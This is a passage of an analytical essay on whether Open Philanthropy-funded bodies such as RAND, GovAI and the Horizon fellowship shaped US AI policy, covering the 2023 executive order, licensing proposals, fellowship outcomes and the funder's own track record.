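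Some of the money came too late to pay for much of the drafting. Matheny received the $10.5 million gift in the month Biden signed the order, and the $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center followed in 2024. The April gift and some biosecurity funding from the same spring came early enough, but RAND told Politico that this money had no bearing on its recommendations. Even if that is true, the money could have helped by paying for staff and research. But testimony and a few pages of draft text cost little, and RAND, which was running four federally funded research centres at the time, could have found the money elsewhere.

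Matheny's access did not depend on the gifts either. On its page for a 2024 gift, Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. It was backing someone officials already listened to, although it had paid to create CSET.

If there was an 80% chance that RAND would have given the same help without the gifts, the reporting provision had a 72% chance of being included without them, compared with 75% with them. The gifts account for three of those 75 points, so there is a 1 in 25 chance that they were decisive. That chance would be somewhat higher in a comparison with a world where Open Philanthropy had funded none of these institutions, because Buchanan might not have been in the White House.

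### The licensing plan that Congress did not pass

In the spring of 2023 Alstott was also promoting a stricter policy that would have required companies to get a government licence for advanced AI. Politico described his efforts that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. On 19 April, the day of Matheny's Senate testimony, Alstott emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and he said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He told the recipients of the email that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed that he sent the email and said he had wanted secrecy because the document wasn't final.

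Licensing had at least as much visible support as compulsory reporting. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that Matheny called for it that April. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of CNAS, another think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, also called for it. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included licensing in a framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. The senator's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow worked on the licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions.

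Congress never enacted the framework, although the effort behind it had nearly everything that seems to explain RAND's success with the order: the same experts, the same funder, private drafts, and sympathetic officials with former colleagues or fellows nearby. If those inputs are present both when a policy succeeds and when it fails, finding them behind a success is little evidence of what caused it, and studying only the executive order would make RAND's methods look very effective.

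The biggest difference was that Biden could sign an order alone, while a licensing law needed both houses of Congress. The industry was also divided. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The comparison isn't perfect, since a licence is a much heavier burden than a report, which alone would have made licensing harder to pass.

The failure also doesn't prove that Alstott had no influence. An adviser can raise a bill's chance of passing from 5% to 10%, and the bill will still usually fail. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The licensing campaign may have helped the order by making compulsory reports look moderate, or hurt it by convincing opponents that licensing would come next, but nobody has good evidence for either effect.

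Some critics would count the failure as a benefit. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that few companies could meet the terms of a licence and that the largest would become even more dominant. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the rich companies that build them and give smaller rivals an advantage. Their disagreement matters for the value of RAND's advice because a mistake about who gains from a policy does more harm when the policy is stricter.

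### What survived the revocation

In an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted, RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Congress did not act. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The 2023 order had been in force for almost 15 months.

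RAND's contribution seems clearest in compulsory reporting, the part of the order that fared worst. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun using the Defense Production Act to get reports from developers. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular, but had not completed it when Biden left office. Outside researchers estimate that developers trained the largest models released by the end of 2024 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold. The duty would therefore have applied mostly to plans and to training runs still under way, and Trump ended it just as the threshold was starting to matter.

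Unlike the Nunn-Lugar Act, the reporting rule was aimed at a future danger, so its first months were the least valuable. The loss was therefore larger than the dates suggest. If the rule had been meant to last ten years and did equal good in each, the first 15 months would have delivered an eighth of its value. If its value grew by half every year as models became more powerful, the first 15 months would have delivered about 1%.

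The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has outlasted the rule that used it. SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, covers models trained with more than that many operations. California legislators had used the same figure in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They very likely took it from the order, so a threshold RAND had proposed to Congress is now part of a state law. RAND deserves only a little credit for this, however. The European Union chose a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties in its AI Act, so legislators were going to use some measure of computing anyway, though California might have picked a slightly different number.

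The Trump administration revoked the executive order on principle but evidently thought DNA screening worth keeping. Biden's science office had published a screening framework in April 2024, and in May 2025 Trump ordered his own science office to revise or replace it. His AI Action Plan, two months later, said that institutions with federal research money should have to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, which is close to what section 4.4 of the order had required. The idea had been around long enough, though, that RAND can claim little credit for it.

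The US AI Safety Institute may be the most durable product of the Biden policy. Section 4.1 of the order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidance and benchmarks for testing what AI systems can do, and the Commerce Department set up the institute there within days of the order. Members of the House Science Committee soon objected to the institute's plans to work with RAND. Trump's officials kept the institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The United States would probably have had such an institute without RAND, since Britain was founding its own in the same week as the order and several other governments followed.

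In June 2026 Trump signed his own AI order. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release. Officials will look for cybersecurity threats, and the National Security Agency will run a classified process for testing the models. Before the order, CAISI led the government's evaluation of models for national security risks, and deBlanc-Knowles warned that the new process could leave companies unsure which agency to deal with.

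Some of this goes further than Biden's order did, because testing a model before release is a stronger check than reading the developer's report. In other ways it is weaker, since companies can decline. It also bars agencies from requiring licences or code audits before release, which rules out what Alstott had wanted in 2023. His idea of independent assessment has reappeared in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which includes a proposal to place federally funded research centres between the developers and the agencies that do the benchmarking.

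The 2026 order doesn't seem to be a delayed result of the 2023 one. Several experts who commented on it pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed officials about two months earlier. One of them, Will LaRivee, added that Anthropic and OpenAI already had their own testing programmes, so the order arguably formalised what they were doing. The companies had promised such tests in July 2023, before Biden's order, and kept running them after Trump revoked it. Biden's policy did leave the government an office with experience of testing models, which presumably made the 2026 order easier to write.

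## What citations, job placements and surveys show about GovAI and the policy fellowships

An evaluator can examine the dates, drafts and named officials behind the chip controls and the executive order. GovAI and the fellowships usually work further from any single decision. They publish research, advise officials and companies, and train people who may stay in the field for decades, so the evidence they offer is mostly counts. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, a call for applicants, lists the usual evidence: papers in Science and Nature, close work with decision-makers, and alumni in governments, AI companies and think tanks.

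### What the counts measure

Publications are the easiest output to count, but they are also the furthest from policy. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director, Ben Garfinkel, calls 2025 the centre's most productive research year. One of that year's papers estimated that a large data centre would cost about as much in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. That estimate might help an official decide whether to let American companies build there, but the paper changed policy only if it led someone to decide differently.

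A citation in an official document proves a little more, because somebody on the drafting team must have known of the work. But officials often cite research to support a decision they have already made, and those who borrow most may cite nothing. The 2023 executive order, for example, doesn't cite the drafts RAND wrote for it. A citation count can therefore overstate or understate influence, and broader counts also depend on judgement. Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* gives the percentage of the Australian industry department's AI guidelines for business that the institute co-wrote or influenced. That single percentage combines authorship, which anyone can check, with influence, which hardly anyone outside the department can.

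Counts of briefings measure access. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, says in its *2025 Impact report* that it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year. It also reports a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The coalition is better evidence of influence than the briefings because joining it is a public act, though the lawmakers who joined most readily probably agreed already. GovAI holds some of its meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so outsiders can't connect an official's later decision to the discussion.

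Seats on official bodies are the evidence most closely tied to the text of a rule. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. He clearly helped shape the code, but the EU would have found another vice-chair if he had declined, so his effect is the difference between his contribution and what that person would have contributed. The same applies to the staff GovAI lends to Britain's science department and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares their policies.

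### Following one GovAI idea into official texts

Anderljung was also the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 with more than 20 co-authors. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argues that these abilities can appear unexpectedly and that developers can't easily stop a model from being misused or spreading after release. It proposes that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, perhaps through licences. Its initial standards would have developers assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide whether to release it, and monitor it afterwards.

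Biden's executive order followed in October. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model gives three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. All three have close counterparts in the paper's list of four, and the wording of the last is almost identical. The order left out the paper's other example, persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals.

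The unusual phrase "deception or obfuscation" is much better evidence that the drafters used the paper than the round number of 10²⁶ operations. If the match is ten times as likely when the drafters worked from the paper as when they didn't, an evaluator who began 30% confident that they used it would end 81% confident. But the White House had already secured the companies' promises on biological and cyber risks in July, so without the paper the order would probably have had a similar definition in other words. The match is therefore strong evidence that GovAI contributed, but weak evidence that it changed the policy.

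The company frameworks are harder to credit to GovAI, even though they resemble the paper's standards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In each, the company commits to testing for dangerous abilities and tightening its safeguards if it finds them. At the Seoul summit, also in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

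*Frontier AI Regulation* had several co-authors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and OpenAI put the paper on its website. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licences and safety standards seven weeks before the paper came out. A May paper led by Google DeepMind researchers, with co-authors from GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already proposed testing models for extreme risks and acting on the results. So at least two of the three companies had staff working on the idea before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared and might well have written their frameworks without it. None of the paper's co-authors worked at Anthropic, but the company thanked ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, for key ideas behind its framework.

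Jade Leung, an author then at OpenAI, had earlier helped to lead GovAI and is now AI adviser to the British prime minister. If GovAI's early years shaped her views, it may deserve some credit for her contribution, even though she was among the "company staff who might have acted anyway". But she might have reached the same views and jobs without it.

GovAI more plausibly improved the frameworks than caused them. In 2024 its researchers designed a rubric for grading them, and in 2025 the centre made advising companies on framework design one of its main activities. Comparing a company's drafts from before and after GovAI's comments could measure any improvement, but only the companies and GovAI have those drafts.

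### What alumni do, and what they say

GovAI has put growing effort into training. Its three-month seasonal fellowships had 36 participants in 2024 and either 74 or 81 in 2025. The annual report gives both figures, but only 81 matches the 125% increase it reports. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. About 60% of alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after they finish, and most of the others are studying, hold temporary posts or work in other fields. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents the research projects of the latest Washington group, who finished in August, too recently to have a career record.

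The Horizon fellowship is longer and leads more directly into government. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico counted more than a dozen fellows in October 2023. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert for a *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, which closed in February 2026, cites more than 80 full-time placements since 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had by then placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the White House. Think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation have also taken fellows.

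Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a copy of Horizon's call for 2027 fellows, reports that over 90% of alumni move into full-time roles in policy and government and that nearly every fellow finds a host. TechCongress, a separate nonprofit that has placed technologists in congressional offices for more than a decade, has a lower rate. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) cites its founder, Travis Moore, as saying that two thirds of graduates move into public service and nonprofits.

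| Programme | Size | Outcome | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | More than 80 placements since 2022 | Over 90% of alumni in full-time policy and government roles | Horizon |
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 74 or 81 fellows in 2025 | About 60% of alumni in longer-term AI governance roles after a year | GovAI |
| TechCongress | 140 placed, plus 16 in 2026 | Two thirds of graduates in public service and nonprofits | TechCongress's founder |

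These rates can't be used to rank the programmes, because each organisation counts something different. Horizon counts an alumnus at a think tank as a success, while GovAI doesn't count an alumnus who takes a government job unrelated to AI. TechCongress recruits people from technology companies who can return to better-paid work, while many GovAI fellows are at the start of their careers. Good Ventures described what its gifts to RAND's policy training programme paid for but didn't say where the trainees went next. Most of these programmes resemble that of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, but AAAS recruits across all the sciences, so even its long record would be a loose comparison.

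The placement rates also partly measure the funder's own spending. Open Philanthropy funded Horizon, CSET and RAND, and some Horizon fellows and GovAI alumni have worked at the latter two. When a fellow takes a think tank job funded by another Open Philanthropy grant, the fellowship can count a success, the think tank can count a hire, and GovAI may count an alumnus if the person trained there first, even though no new expert has reached the government at that point.

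Surveys can be used to estimate a programme's effect by asking participants what it did for them. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes GovAI's first comprehensive survey of alumni, in which the average respondent thought that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. GovAI did not publish the number of respondents, the response rate or the wording of the questions alongside these averages, and each affects how to interpret them. For example, if 40% of alumni answered and reported an average increase of 50%, while the rest would have reported an average of 10%, the average for all alumni would be 26%. A few respondents who expect to triple their impact can also raise the average well above what most respondents reported.

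Even if the question is well worded and former fellows answer honestly, they are guessing what their careers would have been without the fellowship. They know what they were planning, which is some evidence, but not whether another programme would have accepted them the next month. The two averages are also hard to reconcile. Starting a 20-year career a year earlier adds about 5% more working time, so most of the 50% must come from doing better work or getting better jobs, which is the hardest part of a career to predict.

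*Where do MATS alumni go?* is more careful. It reports that 123 alumni of MATS, a fellowship for technical research on AI safety, answered a survey in 2025. It cautions that people who do well are more likely to answer, and that alumni's views of what MATS did for them are opinions, not controlled estimates.

Testimonials and satisfaction scores are even weaker evidence. A participant in Horizon's part-time Career Accelerator had expected the move into policy to take years but made it "within months", according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Horizon chose that quotation for an advertisement. GovAI reports that 90% of respondents would strongly recommend its online policy course, which 16 people completed. Since 90% of 16 is not a whole number, the figure is either rounded or based on fewer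 respondents.

### Would they have gone into policy anyway?

A programme can reach a 90% retention rate by changing people's plans or by choosing people who already planned to work in policy. Horizon recruits both newcomers and people with experience. Its 2027 call welcomes engineers, doctors and historians with no policy experience. But one Horizon fellow, an economics graduate profiled in Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*, was "returning" to Capitol Hill when he joined a House committee. Erik Schonander had briefed congressional staff for a think tank before he became a TechCongress fellow. Horizon also offers a faster fellowship for people who have worked in government or policy, whose plans it is presumably least likely to change.

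Founders Pledge interviewed "several" current and former Horizon fellows, and all of them said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is direct evidence that Horizon does more than select people who would have entered public service anyway, although Founders Pledge interviewed few fellows and was raising money for Horizon at the time. It also found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but considered it too early to judge the effect on careers.

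The best evidence on how much selection matters comes from four American programmes outside AI: Foster America, Govern For America, the Presidential Management Fellows Program and the Public Rights Project. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compares their fellows with finalists, who reached the last stage but didn't get an offer or a placement. It covers 2,141 people and uses online professional profiles to reconstruct their careers from up to ten years before the application to nine years after it.

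The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the rise in government employment among fellows after the application with the rise among finalists. This removes any constant difference between the groups, such as fellows having always been more likely to work in government. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but remained statistically significant for at least eight years.

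That is a large effect, and it is hard to argue that fellowships only select people who were going into government anyway. But 57% of the finalists who didn't become fellows also worked in government later, so a programme that reported only its own alumni's jobs would have claimed credit for many people who would have entered government without it. The shrinking gap also suggests that fellowships partly speed up entry, since some finalists reached government a few years later by another route. Finalists who didn't reach government were more likely than fellows to be in universities, consulting, law or private companies.

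The method can't remove differences that appear only after people apply. A selection panel may prefer applicants who interview well, and those people would also do better in later job interviews. A finalist without a placement may have had a better offer elsewhere. Both would widen the gap for reasons other than the fellowship.

The 30 points might be too low for Horizon, because AI specialists can earn far more in industry and fewer of them would go through the slow federal hiring process without a fellowship. That process takes 98 days on average, and the researchers suggested in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School that it may itself deter young people who want to serve. Horizon removes much of that trouble and pays a mid-level fellow $130,000 a year, plus $20,000 in stipends. The 30 points might instead be too high, because someone whom Horizon turns down can apply to TechCongress,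 AAAS or GovAI, while an applicant rejected by one of the older programmes may have had fewer alternatives.

Open Philanthropy's $2.87 million for the first 15 Horizon fellows comes to about $191,000 each. If the fellowship raised each person's chance of staying in government or policy by 30 percentage points, each additional person who stayed cost about $640,000, or about $1.9 million if the increase was ten points. Neither figure includes the value of the year the fellows spent working for their hosts.

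### Who would have had the seat

A study of careers can show that a fellowship brought someone into government, but not that the government ended up with more or better staff, because someone else might have filled the same job. The effect on staffing differs between the fellowship year and the job that often follows it.

Horizon pays its fellows during the fellowship, so an office that hosts one usually gains a staff member without giving up a post. Travis Moore founded TechCongress because he had been a congressional staffer "increasingly underwater" on technology issues with no expert to ask. Without a Horizon fellow, the work in such an office would most likely have gone to an overworked generalist, helped by whatever companies' lobbyists sent in. Horizon also reports that most fellows choose among several offers, so several offices that want a fellow must go without one. This suggests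 that displacement during the fellowship year is low.

Some of those offices would have found another fellow. Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy defended their programme in 2023 by pointing to TechCongress and AAAS, which also fund technology fellows in Congress. The comparison may help answer critics who see a conflict of interest in the funding, but it also weakens Horizon's claim to have made the difference, because each programme adds less when there are more of them.

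A permanent job is a stronger case of displacement. The Senate Commerce Committee and several other hosts hired their Horizon fellows full-time. Committees and agencies have fixed budgets, so a former fellow who gets a post usually keeps someone else out of it. The gain is the difference in skill between the two. That difference may have been large in 2019, when few people in Washington understood AI. GovAI now receives about 220 applications for every seasonal fellowship, so the runner-up for a junior AI job is probably much closer in skill to the person hired than before. The fellowships helped the field grow, and that growth reduces the counterfactual value of each new fellow.

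### How much a fellow can do to a bill

In 2023 Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and two of the fellows appear in photographs of a closed forum where senators met technology executives. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship as a chance to take part in "drafting legislation". To an opponent of effective altruism, this looks like control of the whole process.

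The offices described a smaller role for the fellows. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said that its fellow had little to do with AI and mostly helped with the senator's work on a biotechnology commission. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on carrying out the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress passed before the first Horizon fellows could have had much influence on it. All of these offices had a reason to play down a fellow's role once a reporter asked. But Schumer's group didn't turn its May 2024 roadmap for AI policy into a comprehensive law, so even if the fellows had a lot of influence, there is little legislation to credit to them.

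Victoria Houed, whom TechCongress placed as a fellow in the House speaker's office, learned that seniority, committee seats and leadership posts "matter more than whether or not you have good ideas". During her fellowship year she worked on a broadband bill and an antitrust report, and she later helped to shape AI policy at the Commerce Department. Her career fits the theory that fellowships produce results late, once former fellows have risen in rank. Horizon seems to be trying to shorten that delay. For 2027 it has added a senior fellowship for people with 12 or more years' experience, whom it expects to lead projects and advise senior officials.

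The GAIN AI Act shows how hard it is to identify one fellow's part in a bill. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. He had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. His staff didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Both senators had their own reasons to be tough on China, and several others wanted similar restrictions. The Senate put the measure into its annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version that December, so any help the fellow may have given has not changed the law so far.

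Horizon's profiles of its fellows also include two who worked on export controls. One worked on supporting the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other, at BIS, studied how they could reduce the combined risks from AI and biology. Both got offers to stay on in government. Like Khan and Chhabra before the 2022 controls, they were in relevant offices, but they were much more junior and joined after Washington had settled on the policy.

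Fellows may also push policy in different directions. A document that Open Philanthropy updated in 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also valued ideological diversity. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their views, and some fellows have published essays against the most apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. If fellows disagree, their effects on the direction of policy partly cancel out, leaving better-informed drafting. That may be exactly what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund in the early years, but counting laws would not detect it.

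### Comparing people just above and below the line

A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose a programme scores its finalists out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Finalists who score 71 are much like those who score 68, so a clear difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme.

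Suppose that over several years 60 people scored from 70 to 72 and another 60 scored from 67 to 69. Three years later, 45 of the first group (75%) and 33 of the second (55%) are working in policy. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, even if 90% of all the programme's alumni are in policy jobs, because the people with the highest scores would mostly have got those jobs without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points to 37. With only 20 people in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about −9 to 49, too wide to show whether the programme had any effect.

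Horizon has had a little over 80 placements in total, so it would have to combine its cohorts or join with another programme to have enough people to compare. GovAI could reach that number sooner. It expects to host about 100 seasonal fellows in 2026, and with 18,000 applications it must reject many people who are almost indistinguishable from those it accepts. Each year it could choose 40 such finalists and fill the last 20 places by lottery. After five years it would have 100 people in each group, and an estimated effect of 20 percentage points would have a confidence interval of about 7 to 33. A lottery would also remove the doubt that the accepted group was slightly better to begin with.

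The result would describe fellows who were barely admitted. That would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but a hits-based funder may care most about one exceptional person a decade, whom a comparison at the admission line would not detect. Because rejected applicants could join another fellowship, the design would also measure only what GovAI adds when Horizon and TechCongress already exist. Coefficient Giving, which supports much of the field, would still not know the combined effect of all the fellowships it funds.

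Horizon's matching process could also be used to study the effect of placing a fellow in an office. Offices that wanted a particular fellow but lost out to another host could be compared with the offices that got the fellow they wanted. A year later, an evaluator could check whether the offices that lost out had found another specialist, how many AI provisions each group had written, and whether independent experts thought those provisions were any good. This would not measure changes in law, but it would be more direct evidence of the fellowships' effect on policy than alumni's job titles are.

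No AI policy fellowship appears to have published either comparison. Linos and her colleagues came closest by studying finalists for other programmes, but they had to include everyone who reached the last stage instead of only those closest to the cutoff. In 2025 GovAI built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni did next, which it plans to use to improve recruitment and career support. Adding the finalists it turned down would give GovAI most of what the test requires.

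## How the funders and outside reviewers judged the grants

Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to make and renew its grants before anyone had traced their effects on policy. Its staff published their reasons for the largest grant, and its leaders have since given several accounts of what the AI work achieved. A few outsiders have judged the same institutions with less information.

### The bet on CSET and its renewal

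Hits-based giving makes any single grant hard to judge, because one failure does not show that the funder chose badly. If each grant has a 10% chance of a very large success, ten grants will produce none about 35% of the time, and twenty will produce none about 12% of the time. An evaluator can test the approach only if the funder says in advance how often it expects to succeed. Open Philanthropy called its founding grant to CSET an excellent bet in 2019 but did not publish the grant's odds of success.

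The published goals for CSET were to follow technology in the countries that mattered to American policymakers, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare its staff and students for key policy jobs. CSET could have met all of them without changing any policy.

Open Philanthropy was fairly candid about the risks on its grant page for CSET. Besides the danger of early regulation and CSET's dependence on Matheny, it worried that the project was premature, because so little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might not be possible yet. But CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, so it probably leaves out the funder's harshest doubts.

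Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, the event Open Philanthropy had said would make it reconsider. In August, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million for CSET. The founding grant was meant to last until early 2024, so CSET was spending faster than planned or Open Philanthropy wanted it to grow. Either way, the funder could have waited to see how CSET did without its founder.

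The renewal shows that people who had watched CSET closely for two and a half years still thought well of it. The chip controls can't have been a reason for the renewal, since they were still 14 months away, although Saif Khan's main papers on the subject were already out. Matheny's departure may even have helped CSET's case, because one of its goals was to prepare people for jobs like the one he left to take.

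However, a funder that supplies most of an institution's income will find it hard to stop funding it. Suppose Open Philanthropy would have renewed its support 95% of the time if CSET was good and 70% of the time if it was mediocre. Someone who thought the two equally likely would be only 58% confident that CSET was good after learning of the renewal. A refusal would have been much stronger evidence, lowering that confidence to 14%.

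### What the funder claimed as results

Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, reviewed Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants as a group in 2020. His *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) was blunter and written for readers who shared his longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, listed achievements in an annual review in 2024, joined Emily Oehlsen in describing the funder's strategy in 2025, and discussed its track record again in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The table lists the claims in each account about what the AI work achieved and the basis for them.

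| Year | Account | Result claimed | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy (Muehlhauser's review) | Some work on AI governance had probably improved the odds of a good outcome, each piece by very little | Muehlhauser's judgement and a list of examples |
| 2021 | Muehlhauser | Slightly better understanding of which policy goals to pursue, but not enough to act on | His own research and discussions with colleagues |
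| 2024 | Open Philanthropy (annual review) | Grantees contributed to the UK's AI Safety Summit, the US executive order and a dialogue between American and Chinese scientists | The names of the events |
| 2025 | Berger and Oehlsen | The field had made significant progress | Examples of work they valued, some of it by grantees |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | The funder "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security | The growth of MATS, the research fellowship, and its alumni's jobs |

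In 2020, Muehlhauser's examples of work he admired included an AI newsletter, reports from OpenAI, and seminars for congressional staff at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. He chose them regardless of who had paid for the work, so they don't show what the grants achieved.

His 2021 post shows how little the funder then knew about which policy goals to pursue. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field and found very little agreement about which would do more good than harm, perhaps even less than a few years earlier. He named CSET's work on chip supply chains as some of the most informative research since 2015, but he meant that it had helped him think about the problem, not that it had changed what the government did.

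Muehlhauser published this in July 2021, a month before the $38.92 million CSET renewal, so the renewal can't have been based on a settled view of which policies Washington should adopt. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy was still working out how large a return to require from its longtermist grants.

He advised people who wanted to help to build up credibility over years, so that they would hold useful positions during an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies might make the decisions that mattered most. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. On this view, it was far too early to evaluate CSET in 2021. That may be right, but a funder could use the same argument to put off evaluation for decades. It's a weaker excuse now, because we have reached the start of his range, and officials who got training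 or contacts from these grants ought to be having some visible effect.

The 2024 review made the boldest claim about policy, though Berger conceded that the funder's part in the year's events was sometimes modest and claimed only that grantees had contributed. Grantees did contribute to the US executive order, but the White House would probably have issued one without RAND's help.

In late 2024, Muehlhauser tried to correct some misconceptions about Open Philanthropy. He wrote that his team spent almost no time promoting particular policies, and that grantees often disagreed with each other and sometimes argued for nearly opposite policies. This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy dictates policy, but it makes the funder's list of successes less impressive. If one grantee supports a rule and another opposes it, the funder can report a success whether or not the government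 adopts the rule, even if the grantees' efforts cancelled out.

In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen said they were testing different theories of change and adapting to what they learned, but they did not name one that had failed. The evidence that they welcomed disagreement was stronger. Open Philanthropy had run a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and it gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged them. It had also funded two groups that reached different conclusions about whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. RAND found that the models of the time did not add much to the danger, while the other group found that models could help people with little laboratory training.

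Berger admitted in his 2026 letter that he had struggled for years to explain the funder's track record concisely. Before the funder changed its name, his staff drew up a short list of its biggest successes. For housing, they listed New York's City of Yes plan and California's SB 79, which Berger expected to allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. For global health, they listed more than 100,000 lives saved, but for AI they listed no law or regulation.

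Success is easier to claim in housing, because a legislature either passes a bill or doesn't, and anyone can later count the homes built. Berger could also plausibly argue that nobody else would have funded the work. He recalled that the movement to build more housing had almost no organisers when he made his first small grants to it, and that those grants were enough to make Open Philanthropy its biggest funder. But he did not estimate what legislators facing very high rents would have done without the movement.

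Berger's main example for AI was MATS. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to MATS, then a side project run by students, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 fellows at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Berger disclosed that his wife had recently joined its staff. MATS mostly trains technical researchers, so its success is weak evidence about policy. Berger also chose it because it had grown, so the example is not evidence that early grants usually succeed. Checking that would require a list of all the small AI grants from those years and what became of each.

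The list may contain no AI laws for a simpler reason. Critics accuse the funder of controlling Washington, so it has little to gain from boasting about such laws.

### How well the staff predicted their own grants

Open Philanthropy's staff also began attaching probabilities to predictions about their grants in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. They record the predictions in an optional section of the internal document that makes the case for a grant. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as either true or false. Just over half of those, 382, were true.

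Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that those they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy's staff were reasonably well calibrated except when they felt almost certain. Only slightly more than half of the predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true. There were only eight of these, so presumably five came true and three did not. That is a small sample, but if each prediction really had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time.

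Someone who says "50%" about everything can be perfectly calibrated and of no use, so Prieto also calculated the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

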